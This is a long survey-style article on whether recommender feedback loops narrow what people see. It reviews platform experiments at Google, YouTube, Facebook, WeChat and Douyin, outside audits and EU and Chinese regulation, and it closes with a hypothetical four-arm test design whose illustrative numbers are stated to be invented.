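A company may need only to know which of two recommenders is better. Li and colleagues ask when a test with pooled data correctly identifies the better one, even if it gets the size of the difference wrong. They treat a recommender as a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and learns from the results. They measure its regret, which is how much less reward it collects than if it always chose the best option.

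Their main case is the greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best average so far. Suppose 80 per cent of listeners like one song, 20 per cent like another, and the algorithm starts by playing each once. There is a 4 per cent chance that the good song's first listener dislikes it and the poor song's first listener likes it. The good song's average is then 0, the poor song's average will always be above 0, and the algorithm never plays the good song again. Because of such cases, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of plays, T.

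When the greedy algorithm is tested against one that keeps exploring, and their data is pooled, the exploring algorithm still plays the good song occasionally. The song's average recovers, and the greedy algorithm switches to it. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's expected regret in such a test stays below a fixed limit, however long the test runs. The exploring algorithm keeps trying worse songs, so its regret grows at least as fast as log T. The test therefore favours the greedy algorithm, although a well-tuned exploring algorithm would do far better if each ran alone on the platform.

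If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, a test with pooled data tends to identify the better one, since the excess exploration hurts the worse algorithm just as much when it shares data. If the worse algorithm explores too little, the test tends to favor it.

Those results concern reward, and extending them to diversity is an inference. An algorithm that explores too little also narrows what people see. In a pooled test, it would learn from the items the other arm discovered and show a wider range than it could find by itself. Most of the narrowing would happen only after launch, when no other algorithm was exploring. If this is right, pooled tests are least reliable for comparing a recommender that explores with one that does not, which is the most important comparison for this subject.

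Li and colleagues suggest a warning sign to look for as a company gives a new algorithm to more users in stages. If the average result across the whole service gets worse as the apparent winner gets more users, the winner has probably been benefiting from data produced by the other algorithm's exploration. A company could track total diversity in the same way. However, the check compares different periods, so a holiday or a hit release could cause a false warning or hide a real problem.

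### A new recommender in the old one's world

A recommender shapes more than its training data. Creators make what it rewards, and videos become popular partly because it shows them. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Chen Zheng and Zhenyu Zhao of the games platform Roblox define a bias that covers all of these. It is the effect measured when a share ρ of users has the new algorithm, minus the effect of giving it to everyone and letting users, creators and models adjust.

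In the earlier example, if 1 per cent of users had the new algorithm and both arms trained on pooled data, the data would be worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02 to each arm, compared with 3 after a full launch. Even if each arm trained only on its own data, some bias would remain because creators would hardly respond to so small a test.

Zheng and Zhao give two cases from practice. A new thumbnail design showed no significant effect in the tests before its two launches, but the analysis after each launch found a gain. Changes to the ranking formula showed small gains in tests and larger ones after launch. Zheng and Zhao publish no figures and do not explain how they measured the gains after launch, so seasonal changes or improvements elsewhere could account for some of them.

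Zheng and Zhao expect the bias to usually favour the existing system. The greedy algorithm is an exception, because a new system that explores too little does better in a small test than it will after launch. For diversity, the more likely error is that a small test understates a change in either direction. With 1 per cent of the audience, a recommender that favours niche videos cannot make any of them popular, and one that favours hits cannot make them much bigger. This too is an inference, because both of Zheng and Zhao's cases concern gains in a company's key metrics.

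They also advise companies to track how impressions are spread across popular and less popular content as the new algorithm reaches more users, and this check does bear directly on diversity. If this spread changes between a 1 per cent test and an even split, the smaller test missed part of the effect. An even split still mixes the two systems' data, so its result is closer to the effect of a full launch but not the same.

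## Platforms that showed users less familiar content on purpose

Most of the tests so far compared recommenders that companies had built for other reasons, with variety as a side effect. Some platforms have changed a live recommender specifically to show people new videos, lesser-known creators or topics outside their usual range. These tests provide evidence on whether a platform can weaken the feedback loop and how much viewing it loses by trying.

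### Finding an audience for new videos

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether exploration increases the number of videos that find an audience on a Google short-video service with billions of users. Their measure, the "discoverable corpus", is the number of videos that get more than X positive interactions within a period Y. A video loses its extra exposure once it passes a set number of positive interactions, and only the interactions it earns afterwards count.

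An A/B test that splits only the users cannot measure this growth, because both groups share one catalogue. When treated users help a new video succeed, it reaches control users too. Google looked for the same kind of leak in its country test.

Small tests also show each new item too few times. Suppose a service has a million users and 100,000 new videos, and reserves one slot a day for a new video for each user in the test. Each video is shown ten times a day on average if the test includes every user, but only once every two days if it includes 5 per cent of them.

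Su and colleagues therefore used a co-diverted test, in which each arm had 5 per cent of the users and its own 5 per cent of the catalogue. All of a creator's videos went into the same arm. In the example, 50,000 users would explore 5,000 videos, which restores the ten showings a day. The smaller catalogue worsens matches in both arms, as Shen and colleagues found.

The treatment arm reserved slots for videos that were recent or had few positive interactions, while the control arm ran the ordinary recommender.

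| Positive interactions after exploration | Measured over | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The gains at the top of the range mean that exploration found future hits as well as giving obscure videos a small audience. The seven-day gap between the arms also widened over time because creators in the treatment arm later made more videos that reached an audience.

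The number of successful videos does not measure concentration. If the treatment arm had 50% more videos at every level of popularity, its HHI would be a third lower. Whether that happened depends on how much viewing stayed with established videos. Su and colleagues do not report this, or the effect of the reserved slots on engagement.

### Does a larger catalogue keep people coming back?

To link the size of the catalogue to users' satisfaction, Su and colleagues ran a second test in the opposite direction, hiding a different random part of the catalogue from each treated user for four weeks. The number of people who had a satisfying visit each day, as predicted from surveys, fell roughly in proportion to the share of videos hidden, and the loss grew over the four weeks. They infer that a larger catalogue would raise satisfaction, though they expect the gain to level off at some size.

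That inference may not hold, because hiding videos at random removes hits along with obscure videos, and losing the hits may have caused most of the harm. Exploration mainly adds videos that few people have seen yet. No single test measured the whole chain from exploration to catalogue growth to user satisfaction.

Exploration also changes the data that models learn from, and Su and colleagues measured the effect of that change separately. They logged data from one group of users with exploration and another without it, trained the same kind of model on each log, and compared the two models in a system that did no exploring. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploration data, and its advantage kept growing over three months. Since the two models differed only in their training data, the experiment comes close to isolating a feedback loop effect, but it measured satisfaction,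 not diversity.

Su and colleagues also tried a less blunt way to explore than reserved slots, a neural linear bandit, which estimates both the chance that a user will finish a video and how uncertain that estimate is. It ranks each video by a random draw from the plausible range. Suppose the estimate for a popular video is 50 per cent, give or take 1 point, and the estimate for a new video is 45 per cent, give or take 10. The new video ranks higher about three times in ten. As the system learns more about the new video, the range shrinks and the video stops getting these extra chances.

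In a six-week test with 0.3 per cent of users in each arm, the bandit raised the number of different topics each user responded to positively by 1.25 per cent, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. The topic increase is the only result from Google's exploration tests that concerns diversity for individual users. A separate co-diverted test found 5 to 6 per cent more videos with an audience after seven days, a much smaller increase than the reserved slots produced.

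### Who pays for exploration

*Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of a similar system at YouTube. The system groups users by taste, picks candidate videos for each group, and gives a scoring bonus to videos it has little data on. The team divided roughly ten million new videos into ten slices and let 6 per cent of users explore each slice. More videos passed each threshold of daily showings, and overall engagement was 0.05 per cent lower. The increase is partly automatic, because the system's own showings count towards the thresholds. Yi and colleagues do not state how long the test ran.

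In a one-week test, one platform showed less familiar content to 2 per cent of users and recommended the best of it to everyone else. Engagement fell by 0.19 per cent in the first group and rose by 0.15 per cent among the rest, an average gain of about 0.14 per cent across all users. Engagement with new videos rose by 8.33 per cent. In a holdback test over several weeks, the platform had 0.04 per cent more daily users with the system than without it.

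The new videos may still be on familiar subjects, though, like the new shows in Spotify's podcast discovery test.

### Facebook turns down one category

Facebook tried to counter the loop for individual users whose feeds had filled up with one kind of video. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) starts with a model of how this happens. The model uses matrix factorisation, in which every reaction changes the scores of similar items, whereas Jiang and colleagues had treated each item separately.

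If an item's score is s, the system predicts that the user will like it with probability σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The true probability is

π = σ(s) + γ · α · r(s), with r(s) = 2.33 · s · exp(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily the user's taste shifts. The factor α keeps the probability between 0 and 1, and equals 1 − σ(s) when the score s is positive and σ(s) when it is negative. People therefore like high-scoring items a little more than predicted and low-scoring items a little less.

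With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62 per cent chance of a like, but the true chance is 79 per cent. If it retrains until it predicts 79 per cent, the user's taste will have shifted too, and the true chance will be 85 per cent. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system never catches up, as long as the items differ along every dimension that it tracks and the user starts with some preference. The proof depends on the assumption that people drift towards what the system already predicts they like.

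Their experiment covered Facebook users for whom videos with borderline nudity, which did not break the platform's rules, had made up an average of more than 25 per cent of what they saw over a week. For three weeks, Facebook multiplied the scores of these videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of the users and left the scores unchanged for another 37,000. The treated group saw fewer and fewer of the videos compared with the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent.

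A feedback loop running in reverse would widen the gap even though the penalty stayed the same, because fewer showings lead to fewer clicks, which lower the score further. Kalimeris and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also measured only one category, so the feeds may have become more varied or filled up with each user's next favourite category. Users who welcome less borderline nudity might not welcome less of other topics, such as football.

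### Three methods in one feed

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, measured variety across a whole feed. They tested three methods on a short-video platform with more than 100 million daily users. The tests lasted 3 to 13 days and involved over ten million people. Like most large recommenders, the platform's system works in stages. It picks thousands of candidates from millions of videos, ranks them roughly, ranks the best few hundred more precisely, and then reorders the remaining few dozen.

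The exploration method sometimes promotes a category the user rarely sees. In the precise ranking stage, it also sometimes demotes one the user watches a lot.

Category correction divides a video's predicted chance of a long watch by the average for its category. For example, a film clip with a 45 per cent chance in a category that averages 40 per cent scores 1.13. A video about religion with a 30 per cent chance in a category that averages 20 per cent scores 1.5 and moves ahead of the film clip.

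Spacing chooses a sequence of videos that combines high predicted interest with little similarity within any ten in a row.

| Method and stage | Repetition in consecutive videos | Categories shown | Average time in app | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, picking candidates | −1.09% | +1.27% | −0.03% | 0.00% |
| Exploration, precise ranking | −1.61% | +0.77% | −0.02% | +0.17% |
| Category correction, rough ranking | −0.86% | +2.76% | +0.10% | −1.30% |
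| Category correction, precise ranking | −3.34% | +3.36% | +0.14% | −0.43% |
| Spacing, precise ranking | −4.65% | −0.18% | +0.02% | −0.82% |
| Spacing, final reordering | −2.31% | −0.06% | +0.08% | −0.26% |

Category correction in the precise ranking produced the largest increases in the number of categories shown and in time spent. Spacing reduced repetition the most, but it mostly rearranged the same range of videos, and people saw slightly fewer categories over the whole test.

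In every test, category correction and spacing increased time in the app but reduced comments, so whether engagement rose depends on the measure. Li and colleagues publish no margins of error, so the smallest changes could be due to chance.

With category correction in the precise ranking, users saw videos from 3.36 per cent more categories, but the videos they watched at length or reacted to covered only 0.41 per cent more. The comparison is rough because the second figure uses broader categories.

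### Fewer stars, or fewer small creators

Two experiments changed whose videos people saw. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues report one that ran from 8 to 15 January 2021 on a video platform they call Platform V. For a tenth of its users, the platform stopped recommending a random 15 per cent of its most-followed creators, fewer than one in 2,000 of all creators.

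The typical creator recommended to treated users had 25.64 per cent fewer followers than the typical creator recommended to the control group. Treated users watched for 1.34 per cent less time but uploaded 2.71 per cent more videos, and the extra videos drew about as many reactions as usual. Zeng and colleagues suggest that people who watch less have more time to make videos, or that seeing creators with fewer followers makes success look attainable, but they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

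The trade of less viewing for more uploads looks better in this sample than it would across the platform. The sample contains only people who had both watched and uploaded in the previous month. They supply about 90 per cent of uploads but account for only about 30 per cent of viewing, and other viewers would add few uploads to make up for watching less. However, any enjoyment viewers got from the extra uploads would not show up as a difference between the groups, because both groups shared the same catalogue.

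Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, describe a test on a short-video platform in Asia from 2 to 12 December 2022. For 4.5 million viewers, the platform hid half of the videos by creators with fewer than 1,000 followers. Another 9.1 million viewers saw the usual selection. These small creators make up about 99 per cent of all creators on the platform.

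Watching time rose by 0.33 per cent in the treated group. Small creators' videos were weaker on average, since viewers finished 16 per cent of them, compared with 36 per cent of other creators' videos. The result casts doubt on a simple reading of Google's removal test, because here a smaller catalogue led to more viewing.

The most active viewers, who account for about half of all views, responded significantly worse than the others. Hu and colleagues report that these viewers watched less, but the fall was only about 0.1 per cent and could be chance. The number of categories they watched fell by about 0.2 per cent, while for less active viewers it did not change. By this measure, hiding half of the videos by nearly all creators made little difference to the diversity of what individuals watched.

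They also argue that small creators cover more topics, with an average HHI of 0.10 across the topics of each creator's own videos, against 0.15 for other creators. But a creator who uploads one video has an HHI of 1, so an average of 0.10 suggests that the calculation counted creators who uploaded nothing as zero. If so, the averages mostly reflect what share of creators uploaded that week.

In a second experiment, from 18 March to 1 April 2022, the platform raised the ranking of videos by 480,048 small creators. These creators got 266 per cent more exposure than a control group, uploaded 5.87 per cent more videos and gained nearly four times as many new followers. A platform could not do this for 99 per cent of creators at once, because raising some videos in a feed lowers others.

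### Friends against the algorithm on WeChat

Friends can also introduce people to unfamiliar content. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) describes a two-week experiment with 2,141,267 users of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. One group saw articles that an algorithm picked, another saw articles their friends had shared, with signs of the friends' approval, and a third saw friends' articles without those signs.

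WeChat sorts articles under 60 subject tags. An article counted as new to a reader if they had not clicked on anything with its tag in the month before the test. Huang and colleagues also calculated how much each article would add to the Shannon entropy of the reader's past clicks. For someone who had clicked on six sports and six politics articles, a cooking article would raise entropy from 0.69 to 0.91, while a seventh sports article would leave it almost unchanged.

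Exposure and consumption diversity moved in opposite directions. Articles from friends were about 1.3 per cent more likely to be new to the reader than articles the algorithm chose. But among the articles people clicked on, the algorithm's were 2.82 per cent more likely to be new than those from friends without signs of approval. Although readers in all three groups preferred familiar subjects, the algorithm was better at finding unfamiliar articles they would open. Signs of friends' approval also helped, but less.

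Huang and colleagues conclude that their results challenge worries about filter bubbles, but the evidence for that is limited. Each clicked article from the algorithm added only 0.005 more entropy than one from friends. When a user ran out of friends' articles, WeChat filled the gap with the algorithm's choices, so the test probably understates the differences. More importantly for feedback loops, the comparison month stayed fixed. If a reader took up cooking during the test and clicked on ten cooking articles, all ten would count as new, even if cooking had by then crowded out every other topic.

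### Does variety cost engagement?

One view is that showing users less familiar content reduces engagement. Zeng and colleagues found that people watched less when a platform hid some of its popular creators, and Hu and colleagues found that they watched more when it hid small creators. YouTube users who were shown exploratory recommendations were slightly less engaged. In Spotify's podcast test, personalized recommendations drew more listeners but narrowed what they listened to, which is consistent with this view.

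The other view is that less familiar content lowers engagement only for a short time. Facebook's *Instagram diversified notifications* (2020) illustrates this with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for a topic. In one version, drawing a ball adds another of the same colour, so whichever colour leads early tends to keep its lead. In the other, drawing a ball adds one of a different colour, and the colours even out. Facebook expected a service like the first urn to hold people's attention at first but bore them later, and a service like the second to hold less attention at first but more later. It based this expectation on reasoning, not on a test result.

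Engineers at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, tested removing the step that keeps similar images apart in users' feeds, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* (2026), which summarises their post. Users saved more images on the first day, but by the second week the effect had turned negative. Time spent fell by more than 2 per cent. According to the post, which enggist reproduces, the feedback loop makes matters worse because people who see a narrower feed produce narrower data. The test does not separate that effect from boredom.

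At Pinterest, less variety would have looked better in a one-day test, but more variety looked better after two weeks. Zeng and colleagues measured for eight days, Hu and colleagues for eleven, and Li and colleagues for only three in some tests, so their results are hard to interpret and could have reversed later. They might not have, though, because users who miss a favourite star have a different complaint from users who see the same thing too often.

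Newer results mostly support the second view. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a test, on 10 per cent of users at Kuaishou, of a method meant to recover interests that biased training had suppressed. Kuaishou is the video app that ran the random showings in *KuaiRand*. The method raised diversity, the number of daily users and a seven-day measure of retention, and people finished 0.28 per cent more videos. However, companies are more likely to publish diversity methods they kept than ones they dropped, so published results probably make variety look better for engagement than it is.

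The kind of variety may matter as much as the length of the test. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) analysed hundreds of thousands of user activity records to see what predicts a return visit. After adjustment for how much people had seen, light contact with many categories was associated with fewer returns, while deep engagement across different categories was associated with more. This is a correlation, and people who find nothing they like may skim many subjects before they leave. But several of these tests relied on a count of categories, which doesn't distinguish light contact from deep engagement.

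## Tests run from outside the platforms

Most of the tests described so far needed a company's cooperation. Without it, researchers cannot change a platform's ranking formula, withhold data from its models or keep some users on an old version. They can still randomise what people see on a site they build themselves, how paid volunteers use a real app, or how automated accounts behave on one.

Each kind of outside test has a different limitation. A home-made site has no model trained on millions of users. Volunteers use the real recommender, but researchers learn only what the volunteers report or record. Software accounts can log every video the platform shows them, but no person is watching those videos. Outsiders also cannot calculate the HHI or Gini of a whole catalogue, because that requires data on every user's plays.

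### A copy of YouTube with tilted suggestions

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembles YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for the four experiments reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Their co-authors Chaney and Stewart had also worked on the 2018 simulation in which repeated retraining made users' choices more alike.

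In the first three experiments, each participant started with a "seed" video, about gun control in the first experiment and the minimum wage in the other two. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates with one from a randomly chosen side. The site then offered four more videos on the same issue, drawn from YouTube's own recommendations. In the balanced version, two of the four shared the slant of the video the participant had just watched and two opposed it. In the slanted version, three shared it and one opposed it. The participant chose one, watched at least 30 seconds and got four new options. This continued for up to five videos in all.

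The slant changed what people watched. With the slanted version, the share of liberal videos was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives than with the balanced version.

Clicking at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points. The recommendations tilt towards the last video watched, so a random clicker's first choice matches the seed 75 per cent of the time, the second 62.5 per cent, the third 56 per cent and the fourth 53 per cent. The average is 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the balanced version.

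The slanted version sometimes changed viewing time as well. With it, moderates who started with a liberal video in the third experiment stayed 7.3 minutes longer, and moderates who started with a conservative video in the first experiment left 4.9 minutes sooner. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

Participants' opinions hardly changed. Liu and colleagues surveyed them about a week before the session and again right after it, scoring their views on the issue from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The slanted version had a detectable effect in only two groups, both in the third experiment. Conservatives who used it ended 0.03 further to the right than those who used the balanced version, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended 0.05 further to the right. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have detected a large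 one.

The seed video had a slightly larger effect. Among moderates shown slanted recommendations, those who began with a conservative video ended slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one, which suggests that the survey could detect a change in opinion.

The fourth experiment tested the idea of a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Its 1,032 participants watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase made no detectable difference to their opinions. Liu and colleagues had to construct these sequences because the YouTube recommendations they collected did not become more extreme, and extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

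Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to short-term effects on two issues. They cannot rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or on a small group of susceptible people. In their site's feedback loop, recommendations depended only on the video just watched, not on earlier viewing, and no model was retrained on people's choices.

### Narrower viewing without changed minds

This experiment tested whether a narrow feed changes opinions, although it is sometimes read as evidence against filter bubbles. The slanted version was narrower by design. The entropy of each list, counting liberal and conservative videos as two categories, was 0.56 instead of 0.69, and participants' viewing shifted as well. Opinions changed little over 23 minutes, but the experiment did not measure how much a real recommender narrows a feed over a year.

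Stray and colleagues proposed a loop model in which one link is the effect of what the system shows on what people think. Liu and colleagues tested that link and found it weak over a single session. A loop that runs only through clicks and training data, like the toy app's, doesn't need that link.

Liu and colleagues describe a longer study on YouTube itself that had a similar result. Among more than 2,000 frequent users, nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

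### Paying people to switch personalisation off

Researchers can also take personalisation away from people who already use it. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which some participants were paid to give up personalised recommendations for four weeks and others to stop using the app. A control group carried on as usual. The trial ran from 31 May to 26 June 2022. Gao (2022) registered it as *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*, with a planned 75 people per group.

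People who gave up personalisation used Douyin less after the four weeks ended. They also reported working or studying more efficiently and viewed the app more negatively. People who had stopped using Douyin returned to about their usual level of use, and their mental health scores were lower, which surprised the researchers. Cognitive ability and polarisation of opinion did not change in either group. However, a simple comparison of two groups of 75 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.46 standard deviations, so the study could have missed moderate effects.

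Gao (2025), in *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, describes a larger version that followed from 9 December 2024 to 5 January 2025, with a target of 250 people per group. According to the analysis plan by Gao, Gao and colleagues, *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, participants uploaded weekly screenshots of their phones' screen-time reports, and a program checked eight times a day whether their Douyin accounts were online. Those who kept to their assigned rule earned an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) a week.

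The plan covers these outcomes:

- time on Douyin and other apps, and how often people logged in
- offline activities such as reading, exercise and seeing friends
- loneliness, happiness, stress, anxiety, concentration and sleep
- self-rated efficiency and two tests of cognitive skill
- opinions on four issues, such as whether hard work or luck matters more

The experiment's outcomes do not include variety. The closest item is whether participants agree that the recommendations became worse and less engaging after the first month. The experiment can therefore measure how personalisation affects people's time and mood, but not whether it narrowed their feeds. A short weekly screen recording from each participant would have provided that information.

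The opinion measure may also miss polarisation, because the plan combines the four answers into a single index without stating that answers at either extreme count as more polarised. If the index uses the raw answers, half the group could move to one extreme and half to the other without changing the average.

Participants gave up personalisation by logging out and using Douyin as guests. Logging out also cut them off from the accounts they followed, so the treatment removed more than personalisation.

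Similar studies have focused on the same kinds of outcome. In *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025) ran a two-week field experiment with 612 people in the EU and studied mental health, problematic use and political polarisation. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) examined how TikTok users' behaviour and experiences would change without a personalised feed. In a follow-up on Douyin, *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) mention avoiding "information cocoons" as a benefit of the research, but they track whether people switch personalisation off and how long they use the app.

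### Software that imitates viewers

Researchers who audit a platform with software agents can record variety, because they can log everything the platform recommends. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate two people. They recorded 1,719 videos that the two watched on their usual apps, interviewed both with an automated system, and trained a model to predict from a video's frames and sound how long each person would watch it.

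The researchers ran the agents on new accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, and measured breadth by counting the distinct categories in each run of 50 consecutive videos. After 800 videos, the count had fallen by 20 per cent for Persona A and 40 per cent for Persona B. The paper's introduction describes narrowing "across platforms", but this experiment covered only Bilibili.

Some narrowing is almost inevitable with a new account, because the platform starts with no data on the user. As at the German news site, the change combines learning about fixed tastes with any reinforcement caused by the platform's choices. The audit had no comparison account that watched at random, which would have shown how much the count changes when there is no consistent taste to learn.

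To measure how easily a user can leave a narrow feed, Zhao and colleagues let each agent watch 400 videos as usual and then reversed its behaviour for another 400. A video that the agent would have watched for longer than 90 per cent of others now got one of its shortest viewings. The escape score compares the categories in the two phases:

E = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are category i's shares of the feed before and after the reversal, and mᵢ is their average. The score is 0 if the mix stays the same and 1 if the two phases have no category in common. If comedy falls from 80 to 40 per cent of a feed and science fills the rest in both phases, the score is 0.12.

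| Platform | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Bilibili's feed changed most for both agents. Douyin's changed second most for Persona A and least for Persona B, so two agents are too few to rank Douyin against Kuaishou.

Even an unchanged feed would score above zero, because any two samples of 400 videos differ a little by chance. With 100 equally common categories, it would score about 0.1, close to Douyin's result for Persona B. Zhao and colleagues report no score for an agent that kept its behaviour the same, so it is hard to tell how much of each score is a response to the reversal.

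An agent can get a high escape score without getting a more varied feed. On Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5 to 6.25 per cent of Persona A's feed after the reversal, and two kinds of music performance became the largest categories, with 18.5 per cent between them. But the new feed was about as concentrated as the old one. Its top ten categories made up 51 per cent of the feed, compared with 50.5 per cent before the reversal.

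Other audits suggest that the direction of change depends on the topic. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts with assigned interests for up to 16 days, using a language model to judge which videos matched each account's interest. TikTok generally adapted more strongly to an interest in cooking than to one in a polarising topic, and it steered accounts away from vaccines and climate change towards neutral videos. US politics was the exception: TikTok reinforced that interest, and the political videos drifted left, whereas earlier audits had found a drift to the right.

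### An agent's feed and a person's

Even the trained agents were rough imitations. Persona A's agent misjudged viewing time by an average of 5.1 seconds, while the real person's median viewing time was 5.0 seconds. Persona B's agent was off by an average of 19.1 seconds, no better than a general-purpose language model without the training. With errors this large, a recommender that learns from viewing time will learn preferences that differ from the real person's.

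Agents can also send much stronger signals than people do. The accounts that Pecher and colleagues ran watched every matching video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it, while the two real people in the *PersonaAct* data liked 6.5 per cent of what they saw. An account that responds so consistently to one subject could narrow its feed faster than a person would.

The agents in these audits do not get bored with a subject, hear about a video from a friend or close the app in irritation, and their tastes stay as the researchers set them. An audit can therefore show how the platform responds to a given pattern of behaviour, but not how a person would respond in turn, which is the other half of the feedback loop.

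In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), accounts in the United States that performed identical actions received feeds with a Jaccard overlap of only 25 to 38 per cent. A difference between the feeds of two accounts with different interests therefore means little unless it is larger than the difference between accounts that behave identically. The paper also concludes that TikTok's recommendations had become considerably more diverse over three years, so an audit's findings can go out of date quickly.

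### Europe's feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommender that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to infer what someone likes. The rule covers services that about 10 per cent of the EU's population use each month. Platforms that break the Act can be fined up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of designated services.

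The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* in September 2026. Under these guidelines, platforms should present the profiled and non-profiled feeds equally and should not nudge people towards the profiled one. While the non-profiled feed is on, platforms should also stop collecting and processing data to profile the user.

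Switching off profiling would interrupt the part of the loop that runs through one person's history. It need not make the feed more varied, because a platform can comply by showing everyone the most popular videos. A list of popular items can concentrate consumption more than personal suggestions do, as it did in Spotify's podcast test. A person who switches off profiling might leave a narrow personal feed but end up watching the same popular videos as everyone else.

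The Act also requires independent audits, but *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that auditors checked the non-profiling option in very different ways. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an effect. The auditors for Facebook and Instagram confirmed that users could find and change the option. Neither check, as the auditors described it, measured how varied the resulting feeds were.

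In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) identify four topics that run through this year's risk reports from 12 services: the EU's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. Diversity of recommendations is not one of them, though some 2026 reports were still unpublished on 1 December. The experiments that platforms publish in research papers remain a much better source on diversity.

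### Access to the data

The Act lets outside researchers get publicly accessible data directly from the largest platforms. Since 29 October 2025, they have also been able to apply for internal data through national regulators, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Applicants for internal data must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. The regulator has 80 working days to forward the request to the platform or explain why it will not, though it can extend that deadline.

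The research must concern a "systemic risk" to the EU or the measures platforms take against one. The official list includes harm to freedom of expression and information, to civic debate and to people's mental well-being. It does not name narrow recommendations, so researchers studying diversity would have to link them to a systemic risk, which is easier for news than for music or shopping.

The European Commission reported in *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) that by 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them. Most sought data from social media platforms on risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features.

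Access to a platform's logs of what it showed and what people played could fill the largest gap in outside research by letting researchers calculate collective diversity. But it would not let them assign users to different recommenders. Unless the logs come from an experiment the platform has already run, researchers would still have to separate the recommender's influence from what people would have chosen anyway.

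Access to public data matters more for audits with software agents, which have to collect what they are shown. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researchers' access to public data, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). X has since agreed to provide that access free of charge and to stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. It has six months from July 2026 to make these changes, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The joint board of national regulators had judged X's action plan as a whole insufficient.

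### China's campaign against information cocoons

On 24 November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies announced a campaign against several common problems with platforms' algorithms. The first was the "information cocoon", the usual Chinese term for a filter bubble. The agencies told platforms to build safeguards against cocoons, make recommendations more diverse and stop pushing very similar content to keep people hooked. They also barred platforms from forcing users to choose interest tags. The campaign was due to run until 14 February 2025.

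The second Douyin experiment ran entirely within those dates. Random assignment still makes its groups comparable, but the personalisation that some participants gave up may have been changing at the time, so the results may not apply to Douyin's algorithm before or after the campaign.

The *PersonaAct* audit also does not show whether the campaign worked. It appeared in January 2026, almost a year after the campaign's end date, and found narrowing on Bilibili. But the researchers had no results for the same agents from before November 2024. An outside test of a rule like this needs agents running on the platforms before the regulator acts, and preferably also on a similar service that the rule does not cover.

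## How to separate the loop's effect from the effect of personalisation

No randomised test so far has separated the static effect of personalisation on diversity from the effect of the loop. A platform could separate them by running four versions of its service side by side for about three months.

### Four arms

Suppose a short-video platform assigns its users at random to four equal arms. Arm P shows a popularity list. The other three show personalised feeds from models that retrain every week, and these arms differ only in their models' training data. All the numbers in this example are invented.

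| Arm | What users see | What the model learns from | Mean entropy, week 1 | Mean entropy, week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Popularity list | No model | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| R | Personal feed | Responses to random videos | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| S | Personal feed | Clicks in arm S | 1.40 | 1.31 |
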